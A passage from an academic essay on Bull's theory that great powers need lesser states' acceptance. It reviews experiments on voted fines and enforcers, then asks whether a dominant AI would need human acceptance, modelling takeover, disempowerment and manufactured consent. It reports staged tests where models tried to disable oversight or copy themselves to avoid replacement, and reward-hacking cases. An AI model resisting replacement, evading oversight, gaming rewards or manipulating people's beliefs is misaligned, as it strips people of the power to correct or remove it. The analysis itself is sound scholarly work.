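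The result for the severe fine fits poorly with Bull's argument that great powers need lesser states' acceptance. Once the fine exceeded the gain from cheating, compliance hardly depended on who had chosen it. However, the fine cost nothing to enforce and was applied to every offender. Tyran and Feld point out that severe penalties may need much more expensive enforcement outside the laboratory, and a great power's need for acceptance depends heavily on that expense.

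On average, the students said they expected the other two to contribute about 25 per cent if neither had voted for the fine and about 95 per cent if both had. Students who expected more also gave more, so the vote seems to have worked largely by convincing people that others would obey. Tyran and Feld draw the same conclusion in the published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006). This mechanism differs from Hurd's internalisation, in which a state follows a rule because it has come to think the rule proper. A state that obeys because it expects its neighbours to obey has a reason to stop as soon as it loses confidence in them.

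### Separating the vote from the voters

Groups that vote for a fine may simply contain more cooperative people. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) avoided this problem in an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs drawn from groups of four. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. A proposed fine would cut the defector's 60 points to 48, so a player who was sure the other would cooperate would earn more by cooperating too.

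Each group voted on the fine. The computer then either counted the votes or ignored them and decided at random, and the players learned which it had done. This let Dal Bó and colleagues compare players who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group or the computer had made the decision.

Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it and 58 per cent if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that, across all voters, a fine chosen by the group raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points, 14 of them because the group had chosen it.

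In Tyran and Feld's experiment, students who voted against a mild fine contributed slightly more than its supporters once their group had adopted it, 68 per cent against 62. But a group of three that adopts a fine by majority can contain only one opponent, and the result for opponents comes from fewer than 30 students. This is weak evidence of whether a vote binds the people who lose it. The weakness matters a good deal for great powers, because the states whose acceptance is most in doubt are often those that argued against the privilege, as Australia did at San Francisco.

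It is also unclear why the vote helped. Dal Bó and colleagues report that the effect did not come from what players learned about each other from the result. Perhaps a group's decision makes cooperation the obvious choice even when nobody learns anything new from it. Under the fine, cooperating paid more only if a player thought the partner at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate, so a little extra confidence could change the best choice.

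*The Democracy Effect* confirms the result in the same data using a different statistical method. It finds no such effect in a second experiment, in which people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If people felt a general duty to obey rules their group had chosen, the effect should have appeared there too. The tasks differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that voting helps mainly where people need to coordinate. Much of international order depends on such coordination. A government that forgoes nuclear weapons, for example, wants to know that its neighbours will do the same.

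### Elected and appointed enforcers

Great powers both propose and enforce rules, and several experiments vary how a group gets its enforcer. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) ran a public-goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. Some groups elected a monitor who could punish players for contributing too little, while others had one chosen by lot. The monitors had the same powers, but farmers contributed more under the elected ones. In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri combine the games with observations of 1,541 of these farmers and likewise find that the benefit of a central authority depends on how it came to power. The setting is a strength of the study because, as F1000's *Legitimate authority?* notes, the farmers belonged to existing communities,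 whereas most laboratory players are strangers.

An election gives the winner a mandate, but it also lets voters choose someone suitable. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect one member to set everyone's contribution to a public good. The groups reached full contribution mainly because they chose public-spirited leaders and replaced those who failed to deliver. In some groups, a bare majority used its leader to exploit the rest. Voters can benefit from an election even if it doesn't make anyone feel a stronger duty to obey.

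Castillo and Hamman (2020), in *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions*, tried to remove this advantage. They had 435 students in Guayaquil, Ecuador, play in groups of five. After ten rounds without punishment, each group got a manager who could spend up to 10 points a round, raised by a tax on all members, to punish others. In half the treatments, the group elected the manager after seeing what everyone had contributed. In the other half, the computer chose the manager, with a 75 per cent chance of picking the highest contributor, and the players knew those odds.

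Punishment raised contributions in both cases, but the players contributed no more under elected managers than under appointed ones. Castillo and Hamman cite two earlier studies that also found no difference, one by Castillo with other colleagues and one by Hargreaves Heap, Tsutsui and Zizzo. These results weaken the case for treating the Ugandan finding as a general rule. They do not show that an enforcer's legitimacy is irrelevant, because the computer usually appointed the most generous player, who may have had a good claim to the post. A manager who had seized the post, or whom the players thought unfit for it, would be a closer parallel to a great power that lesser states do not accept.

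Managers who had to win re-election every three rounds contributed as much as everyone else. Those elected only once or appointed by the computer contributed much less than the people they policed. Bull wanted great powers to show restraint. In the experiment, restraint came from the risk of being voted out, which the permanent members of the Security Council do not face.

Choosing their own rules may also do little for groups that do not want order. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people by how they had behaved in an earlier game and grouped the uncooperative ones together. These groups cooperated well under fixed rules with high punishments, but failed when they had to develop their institution by voting. If lesser states distrust one another enough, rules imposed by a great power could therefore keep more order than rules the states negotiate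 themselves.

### Helping an enforcer

A great power often needs other states to help it as well as obey it. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, came closest to measuring such help. In their game, an authority could punish one "citizen" after everyone had contributed. The other citizens could then help or hinder the authority. Their choice is a better sign of acceptance than their contributions, because they no longer had a punishment to avoid.

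Dickson and colleagues varied how an authority was paid and how much citizens could see of what it did. When citizens could see its actions, they were readier to help an authority on a fixed salary than one that profited from the penalties it collected. The review *Punishment* describes a similar result from an experiment with real leaders in Liberia, whose punishments promoted cooperation only when they received a flat fee. On this evidence, a great power that repels an invader and then keeps a province for itself should find fewer states willing to help it next time.

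Such comparisons are hard to interpret because whatever changes people's willingness to comply for its own sake usually changes their material incentives too (Dickson, Gordon and Huber 2022, *Identifying legitimacy*). For example, an enforcer who keeps the fines may impose more of them, so people might obey the enforcer more out of fear while respecting the enforcer less.

People's view of an authority's legitimacy also depends on what it punishes. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports five experiments in which people judged an authority that had punished someone. In the first, with more than 500 participants, some read about an act they mostly thought acceptable and others about one they thought wrong. Those who sympathised with the act considered the authority less legitimate and were less willing to comply with it in future.

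Of the laboratory findings, this one bears most directly on just change, since it suggests that enforcing one rule people think unjust can make them less willing to obey an authority's other rules. But it concerns what people say they would do, and saying so has no consequences for them. In the nuclear case, resentment at the privilege of the five had little effect on whether states kept to the treaty's central rule, let alone to unrelated ones. Apparently, states with a strong interest in an order can think worse of its managers and still comply.

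### Unequal power in the laboratory

Players can also create an enforcer themselves. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let group members give one another their power to punish. Groups in which everyone punished separately failed to stop free-riding, while groups that could transfer the power sustained cooperation. Members who contributed but did not like to punish gave their power to those who would use it for the group. This resembles Clark's account of hegemony as a status that others bestow.

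A strong member may become a group's manager without the others granting it that role, however. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, made punishing cheaper for some members than for others. Without discussion, groups tended to leave the task to the strongest member, the one who could punish most cheaply, even when that member lost money by it. This result supports Waltz's expectation that very strong states will take on more than their share of common work, since strength alone was enough to single out a manager. But the strongest player did not ask for special rights in return, such as a veto or a sphere of influence, so the experiment does not show how the others would have responded to such a claim.

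Central enforcement also does less good when the enforcer has poor information. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* examines games in which players receive imperfect information about what others contributed. Giving one player all the power to punish stopped the punishment of people who had cooperated, but did not increase cooperation. Great powers often have to act on disputed evidence, as the United States did over Iraq's weapons in 2003, and having the right to enforce does not give them better evidence.

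### Security Council approval and support for war

Leaders have long treated outside approval as useful. When President George H. W. Bush announced the start of the Gulf War in 1991, he said America was acting "in accord with United Nations resolutions" (Busby, Kafura and Monten 2020). Survey experiments test whether such approval persuades the public. All respondents read about the same crisis, but only a randomly chosen group reads that the Security Council voted its approval. The effect of approval is the difference in support for military action between the two groups.

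Joseph Grieco and co-authors, in *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), and Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, in work from 2012, are among the researchers who have found that Americans are more willing to support military action that the Council has endorsed. This could happen for at least three reasons:

- Information: people cannot easily judge whether a war is wise, and approval by foreign governments tells them that it probably is.
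- Burden-sharing: people expect countries that vote for a war to help pay for it and fight it.
- Obligation: people think the Council has the right to decide, so that its approval makes a war proper and its refusal makes it improper.

Only obligation involves accepting the Council's authority. A patient can act on a doctor's second opinion without thinking that the doctor has a right to be obeyed.

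Grieco and co-authors favour the explanation that endorsement gives the public information. They found that endorsement mattered most to people who had little confidence in the president, as one would expect if approval serves as a check on his judgement. Chapman's *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (2009) also ties the effect to the public's beliefs about the organisation. Approval from a body that usually resists military action is more informative than approval from one that always agrees.

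The way governments seek approval also fits this explanation. A Security Council resolution passes with nine of the fifteen votes if no permanent member vetoes it, and additional votes add no legal authority. Yet governments that want to intervene often make major concessions to win them. They may want the extra votes as further evidence that the war is reasonable, or as promises of help.

An experiment could isolate the effect of obligation by telling every respondent that all fifteen governments on the Council thought the war wise and that the same allies would contribute the same number of troops. Half would then read that the Council had authorised the war, and half that it had run out of time to vote. Any difference in support between the two groups would be hard to attribute to information or burden-sharing.

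Even a clear effect of obligation would be weak evidence about lesser states, because most respondents in this research are Americans deciding whether to support their own government's management of other countries. In *At What Cost?*, Ryan Brutger and Richard Clark at least ask Americans about their country's privileges. In their survey experiment, liberals disliked American dominance of international organisations because they thought it made the organisations less fair. Bull expected explicit rank to antagonise lower-ranked states, and it seems to put off some citizens of the leading state as well.

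Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024), in *A Seat at the Table*, look more directly at the managed states by studying countries that win a temporary seat on the Security Council. They argue that citizens of these countries become more favourable to the United Nations, partly because people prefer organisations in which their own country has influence. That would support the advice to give secondary powers a share in management. But self-interest would also lead people to like an organisation more because their country has gained a seat in it, and governments that fail to win a seat might grow less favourable.

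### From individuals to states

These findings apply to states only if individuals' attitudes affect what governments do. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested this link by presenting members of the Israeli parliament with a hypothetical crisis and varying what they read about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and expected to suffer politically if they went against public opinion. The result helps explain why Turkish opinion mattered in 2003. It applies less well to governments that do not have to win elections.

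The history between states is a larger obstacle to applying these experiments to international society than the number of participants. Dal Bó and colleagues thought their results most useful for small settings such as villages and firms, and international society has only about 200 members, who deal with one another constantly. But a student has no reason to resent a computer that imposes a fine, because the computer has no interests and no history with the student. Great powers usually impose rules that serve themselves, and they may have invaded the states they expect to comply. Laboratory experiments may therefore understate how much people resist imposed authority.

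*Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* explains that research on national courts usually presents people with a policy they dislike and tests whether a court ruling makes them more likely to go along with it. People who have lived under the same courts all their lives may defer to them out of a loyalty that no great power enjoys abroad. These studies also tend to treat acceptance, acquiescence and compliance as similar outcomes, so they can count a person who gives way because further protest is useless as evidence of a court's legitimacy.

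The most serious limit of these experiments is that the participants are nearly equal and play for small sums. Tyran and Feld's students earned about $16 on average, and the severe fine was worth about $6. No enforcer could ruin a player, disarm the group or keep its position after the session ended. The experiments can therefore show that acceptance helps a manager with modest powers, which supports the reading of Bull's claim on which acceptance makes management easier. Whether an overwhelmingly strong manager would need acceptance at all is beyond what they can test. The severe fine, the nearest thing to such strength in these games, worked almost perfectly without it.

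## Whether dominant AI systems would need human acceptance

The strongest manager anyone has seriously imagined is a dominant AI system, meaning one or more AI systems with more power than human states and the ability to set the terms on which those states live. No such system exists, and whether anyone will build one is a separate question. Bull's argument raises the question of whether AI systems that held the position of great powers would need people to accept that position.

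Scholars of international relations have written little directly about whether dominant AI systems would need human acceptance. Bode's review, *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية*, finds that existing work on AI centres on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) treats AI as a source of power for governments and corporations. Ndzendze and Marwala's *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* has chapters on the English School, realism, liberalism and hegemonic stability theory. But there seems to be no developed account of what Bull's argument implies when the AI itself is the great power. Writers on the risks of AI have come closer, without using Bull's terms, by asking what would happen to people once powerful institutions no longer needed them.

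### The worked example with an AI as manager

In the earlier worked example, a great power policed 100 lesser states. Suppose the manager is now an AI system policing 100 human communities, which could be states or smaller groups. As before, the figures are invented, order is worth 120 to the manager, and policing a community that accepts the manager's role subtracts 0.2 from that. "Worth" here means only that the system acts to bring the outcome about.

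If the system gets the full 120 units whether or not people help, it needs no acceptance once policing a resister takes 1.2 units or less. Automated surveillance might bring the figure below that level. But suppose people produce all 120 units, and only those who accept the system's role do the work properly. If policing a resister takes *r* units, the share that must accept is then *r*/(1 + *r*), which is 0.8 when *r* is 4, 0.5 when *r* is 1 and 0.17 when *r* is 0.2. The required share falls as policing takes fewer units, but it reaches zero only when policing takes none.

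Automation removes it sooner. Let *m* be the share of the 120 that machines can produce without human help, and let policing a resister cost 1. The system breaks even when

120*m* + 120(1 − *m*)*a* = 100 − 80*a*

which gives *a* = (100 − 120*m*)/(200 − 120*m*). When machines do half the work, about 29 per cent of communities must accept. When they do five-sixths of it, none need to. The system does not have to replace everyone. It only has to produce enough by itself to pay for policing everyone.

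The need for acceptance can return if resisters help one another. Suppose machines do all the work and policing one isolated resister costs 0.5, but each further resister adds 0.02 to the cost of policing every other, because they share weapons and information. If all 100 communities resist, the total cost is about 250, twice what order is worth, and at least 36 must accept for the system to break even. A rival AI could have a similar effect. If its help raised the cost of policing each resister from 0.5 to 3, about 64 communities would have to accept.

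| Work done by machines | Situation of resisters | Cost of policing one | Share that must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Isolated | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half | Isolated | 1 | 0.29 |
| Five-sixths | Isolated | 1 | none |
| All | Isolated | 0.5 | none |
| All | Able to combine | 0.5, rising to about 2.5 | 0.36 |
| All | Helped by a rival AI | 3 | 0.64 |

As with great powers, we cannot separate acceptance from self-interest in this example. The example also applies only if the system gains something from an orderly human world. Otherwise, the system would have no reason to manage people and might take the land and energy they live on.

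### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems' dependence on people may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

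States depend on people for taxes, security and law. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If it relies on human soldiers and police, it cannot safely antagonise them or the part of the population they come from, and some of them may refuse orders. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. Even tax collection depends largely on voluntary compliance, which is the domestic version of Hurd's point about the limits of coercion. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work and to make revolts easier to predict and prevent.

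The scenario does not assume that any AI system seeks power. Companies and governments that hand work to machines outcompete those that don't, so each has a reason to continue even if people as a whole lose influence. This creates a problem for Bull's argument, because there may be no moment at which an AI claims a special role that people could refuse. In the milder version of the scenario, citizens have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and they still vote. They might approve of the arrangement throughout, but their acceptance would no longer give them any influence over how they were governed.

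*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. The assumption matters a good deal in the worked example. If governments halted automation when machines did half the work, the system would still need 29 per cent of communities to accept it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would manage to halt it, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which did so for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so the example also shows that people can slowly recover some control.

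Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors such as states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring them revenue and can threaten their hold on power. Rentier states get most of their income from oil or other resources, so they depend less on their citizens for revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to be in a similar position, except that oil runs out while AI keeps improving.

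The record of rentier states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judge the threats to their survival. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he took power, so he had good reason to win people over.

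A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers may therefore still look after people he fears. The comparison is more worrying for a dominant AI, which might neither need people's taxes nor fear them. Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and still serves its citizens well. But Norwegians had a working democracy before they found oil, and they can still vote their government out. If people keep control of their institutions while AI takes over the work, they may end up like Norwegians. For that to happen, the institutions would have to control the AI, so the AI would not be dominant. The change in revenue is also still mostly a forecast. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

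In a related argument, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote in 2025 that AI could let people seize power without the soldiers who normally carry out a coup or the officials who keep the country running afterwards. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that machines obeying a single leader would have carried out.

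Such a leader would depend on the machines instead. If they kept obeying, the result would be a human dictatorship with an unusually loyal army. If they stopped, the leader would already have dismissed the people who might have helped restrain them. In both cases, soldiers and officials could no longer limit a ruler by refusing orders.

### Chips, power stations and courts

For now, AI systems depend on people for everything they run on. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans own all the computers. The most advanced chips need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan. Thousands of engineers keep this supply chain going, and a system that seized a data centre would still need them when the hardware wore out.

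This dependence gives people a good deal of power, but it doesn't mean a system would need their acceptance. Engineers might work for high wages or out of fear. Fear would probably work badly, since making chips takes the kind of initiative that Hurd thought coercion could not produce. Wages would work better, and an engineer can take them from an employer whose authority she thinks illegitimate.

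The dependence may also be temporary. A system able to plan would have a reason to replace the people it relied on before challenging them. Salib and Goldstein expect machines to become better than people at some physical tasks soon, but they think machines could take a long time to do every useful task more efficiently. Training data for some tasks is hard to get, and robots have a poorer sense of touch than people. Mines, power stations and chip factories involve many such tasks, so this could delay dominance for years.

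Dominant AI systems would depend less on law, because courts protect property and enforce contracts only while the parties cannot overpower them. Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract between people and an AI not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

### Gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein think smaller contracts could keep the peace. They class AI systems as low power if people can reliably control them, high power if they could reliably overpower humanity, and moderate power if they fall in between. Their argument is mainly about moderate-power systems, for which a war with humans would be possible but dangerous.

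Under present law, an AI system is property, and its owner may retrain or delete it. One model treats the relationship between humans and an AI system as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the system down. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had held back.

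Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, for example. In their model, each such exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, compared with 5,000 for attacking. But the exchanges can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained more than it would have by attacking.

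This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. If each exchange is instead worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. A system that saw more than a 0.06 per cent chance of trade ending after each exchange would therefore do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would in general just mean that more exchanges were required, but in this case no number of exchanges would be enough. Peace in this model therefore requires great confidence that the other side will go on trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that, even with contracts, a side that expects the other to attack does best to attack first.

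People and AI systems could keep trading even if the AI systems became better at everything. Salib and Goldstein use the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because she could earn $500 from legal work in that time. An AI might likewise hire people to look after its servers if its own computing power had more valuable uses.

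An AI system could profit by hiring people only if they do not consume whatever it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system short of chips could still profit from hiring them, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They add that a very capable system might solve the shortage, for instance by developing fusion power. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, and expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, possibly until many people can no longer afford necessities.

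War's destructiveness gives a system another reason to avoid it, but not necessarily a reason to offer good terms. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both do better by agreeing on a division that gives each more than 40 per cent. If the AI instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war destroys only 2 per cent, it can expect about 97 per cent from fighting and people about 1 per cent. Both still gain from a peaceful division, but it would leave people with between 1 and 3 per cent of the world's resources.

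Gains from trade explain why a powerful AI system might leave people alone, but not why it would need them to think its power rightful. Argentina sold grain to the Soviet Union during the war in Afghanistan without conceding that Soviet troops had a right to be there. The theory closest to the trade argument is Ikenberry's bargain, in which weaker states cooperate because the terms suit them.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal involves a different kind of recognition, because humans would have to grant the rights. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told the *Guardian* that giving AI systems rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". It replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's, so a right need not be absolute. Salib and Goldstein would also attach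 duties to the rights and withhold some, including the rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy. Bull's great powers likewise hold special rights in return for special duties. But people can impose such terms on a system only while it is too weak to refuse them, and a dominant system could decide whether to keep them.

### Rival systems and systems that value consent

If several powerful AI systems competed, each might want human allies. Lesser states have often gained from rivalry between great powers, and in the worked example a rival's help raises the share whose acceptance is needed from zero to 64 per cent. People would be most useful as allies while they still controlled factories, territory or the legal right to run a system.

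But rivals may cooperate with each other instead. Salib and Goldstein point out that if millions of copies of one system had identical goals and could coordinate, they would in effect be a single actor. Competition can also harm the people that rivals compete over. Both superpowers courted Angolans during the Cold War and helped prolong their civil war.

A system might also value human consent for its own sake. If, in the worked example, it counted each accepting community as worth 2 in itself, it would have a reason to seek acceptance even if policing took no resources and machines did all the work. It would want acceptance without needing it, and would still want it as it grew stronger.

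Such a system would be difficult to build. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that developers trained to steer a boat through a video-game course by rewarding it for hitting balloons. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly, and never finished the race. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them when no monsters were left. Chatbot developers commonly have people rate a system's answers, then adjust the system towards the answers the raters prefer. A system trained this way might come to value signs of approval more than freely given approval.

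Even a system that valued consent would have to decide whose consent counted. It could do almost nothing if it waited for everyone to agree, but settling for a majority would mean overriding the rest, and it might define the majority to suit its plans. Bull left the same question open, requiring acceptance by enough states without saying how many.

### Control over present systems

Salib and Goldstein class present AI systems as low-power because people can switch them off. They note that OpenAI has retired older systems based on its GPT-4 model. But a company withdrawing its own product is not much like a lesser state refusing to recognise a great power, and it does not show whether a system that people could not switch off would need anyone's consent.

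Experiments on how systems respond to being replaced are slightly more relevant. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of the AI models Claude and GPT-4 that they would be replaced by systems with different goals. Some of the models tried to disable their oversight mechanisms or copy themselves to another server. The situations were staged as tests, and the models had no realistic prospect of escaping. Still, a more capable system that behaved this way would be acting as though its developers had no right to replace it.

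### Manufactured acceptance

A sufficiently persuasive AI system might be able to produce the acceptance that people could otherwise withhold. Conversations with AI systems can already change some people's opinions.

Convincing a population that it has a rightful ruler, and keeping it convinced for years, is much harder than changing someone's mind on a single question. People would also hear other views, at least while rival systems and human critics could reach them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that could change if people relied on AI for news, advice, entertainment and even friendship. Most of what people knew about the world would then reach them through AI systems, so no single argument would have to be very convincing. Earlier ideologies also needed enough living people to support and spread them, which limited how harmful they could become, but machines could keep spreading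 an idea that harmed everyone who believed it.

In the worked example, persuading a community is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer resources than it saves on policing. If policing a resisting community takes 4 units of resources and policing an accepting one takes 0.2, the system gains by using up to 3.8 units on persuasion. If policing a resisting community takes only 0.5 units, the system gains by using up to 0.3. The system would therefore have a stronger reason to change people's beliefs when they were harder to control.

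Bull's account has a gap when it is applied to AI. Acceptance depends on what others believe, including beliefs that the powerful have planted. Great powers have always tried to plant such beliefs, which is partly why Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that legitimacy does much to constrain a leading state. But governments can usually resist foreign propaganda, as the Soviet Union found when it tried to justify its interventions in Eastern Europe. If an AI could reliably produce the approval it needed, then even if managers need acceptance, as Bull claims, that need might not protect anyone.

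The British philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a stricter test in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. By this test, people's approval of an AI that controlled most of what they read would be weak evidence of its legitimacy. The test is hard to apply because every government runs schools and influences what its citizens think of it. One practical version would be to check whether people still accepted the system's role after learning how it had influenced them and hearing from critics it did not control.

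### Bull's conditions applied to an AI

Bull's condition of restraint would require a dominant AI to avoid conspicuous breaches of the order it claimed to uphold. Other states can see when a great power annexes a province, but people might not notice or understand an AI's breaches. Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws drafted and applied by machines could become too complex for people to understand, in which case few breaches would be conspicuous. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a general right to privacy for a related reason. They argue that wars are more likely when each side has to guess at the other's strength.

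A dominant AI's restraint would be more credible if people could punish it for acting without restraint. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state reassures others by tying itself to institutions that are hard to leave. An AI could do something similar by leaving chip factories and power stations under human control, although it would then be less dominant. Without some such arrangement, people would have to trust the system because it had behaved well so far. Humphreys considers it one of Bull's lasting insights that great powers can undermine order as well as sustain it. People subject to a dominant AI would need some way to tell which it was doing.

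Bull advised great powers not to claim superior rank openly. Among states, this discretion lets weaker governments keep their dignity and some freedom to refuse later. But an AI that followed the same advice might leave parliaments and elections in place while making the important decisions itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost exactly this outcome as a form of disempowerment, in which people nominally hold sovereignty but have lost control of policy. Discretion would help the AI keep people's acceptance by hiding what they had accepted. People would be safer if it had to state its powers openly, even if that caused more antagonism.

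The condition about just change would be hard to meet for another reason. A dominant AI could easily satisfy some human demands, such as those for better medicine or higher incomes. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could be rich in absolute terms and still have little influence over what happened to the world. People's most important demand might then be for control itself, including the right to replace the system or switch it off. Great powers have given up colonies and enlarged the Security Council, but they have rarely agreed to stop being great powers. An AI that met every demand except this one would be treating people generously, but they would have no way to remove it if they changed their minds.

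### Where the analogy fails

Lesser states have armies and territory, and their governments can act together. Turkey could refuse passage to American troops because it controlled its own border, and African states could press for sanctions on South Africa because each had a vote. People under a dominant AI might keep their states, but the AI might already run much of the armies and administrations those states would need to resist it. Governments can also consult each other before answering a great power, whereas an AI could deal with people one at a time, and each person might not know what it had told the others.

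Lesser states are also members of the society that great powers claim to manage. They regard themselves as formally equal to great powers, and great powers usually say they agree. Bull's warning about antagonism depends on this shared idea of equality, since an open claim to higher rank offends partly because it contradicts what everyone professes. People and an AI might share no such idea. The AI might not regard itself as bound by human rules, and people might not accept that an AI could have a rightful role at all. Great powers also depend on their own citizens, who may object to how their governments treat others, as Spanish voters did after the invasion of Iraq, but a dominant AI might have no citizens.

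European empires may therefore be a closer comparison than the great powers at San Francisco. The empires mostly refused to treat colonised peoples as members of international society and ruled many of them for generations without wide acceptance. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing in some ways but who have little influence over the states around them.

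Even empires needed local help. In the early twentieth century, little more than a thousand senior civil servants governed some 300 million people in British India, and they could do so only because Indian soldiers, policemen and clerks did most of the work. When Gandhi launched his campaign of non-cooperation in 1920, he asked Indians to withdraw that help because he believed British rule could not survive without it. If a dominant AI staffed its own offices and armies, people could not resist it even by refusing to work for it.
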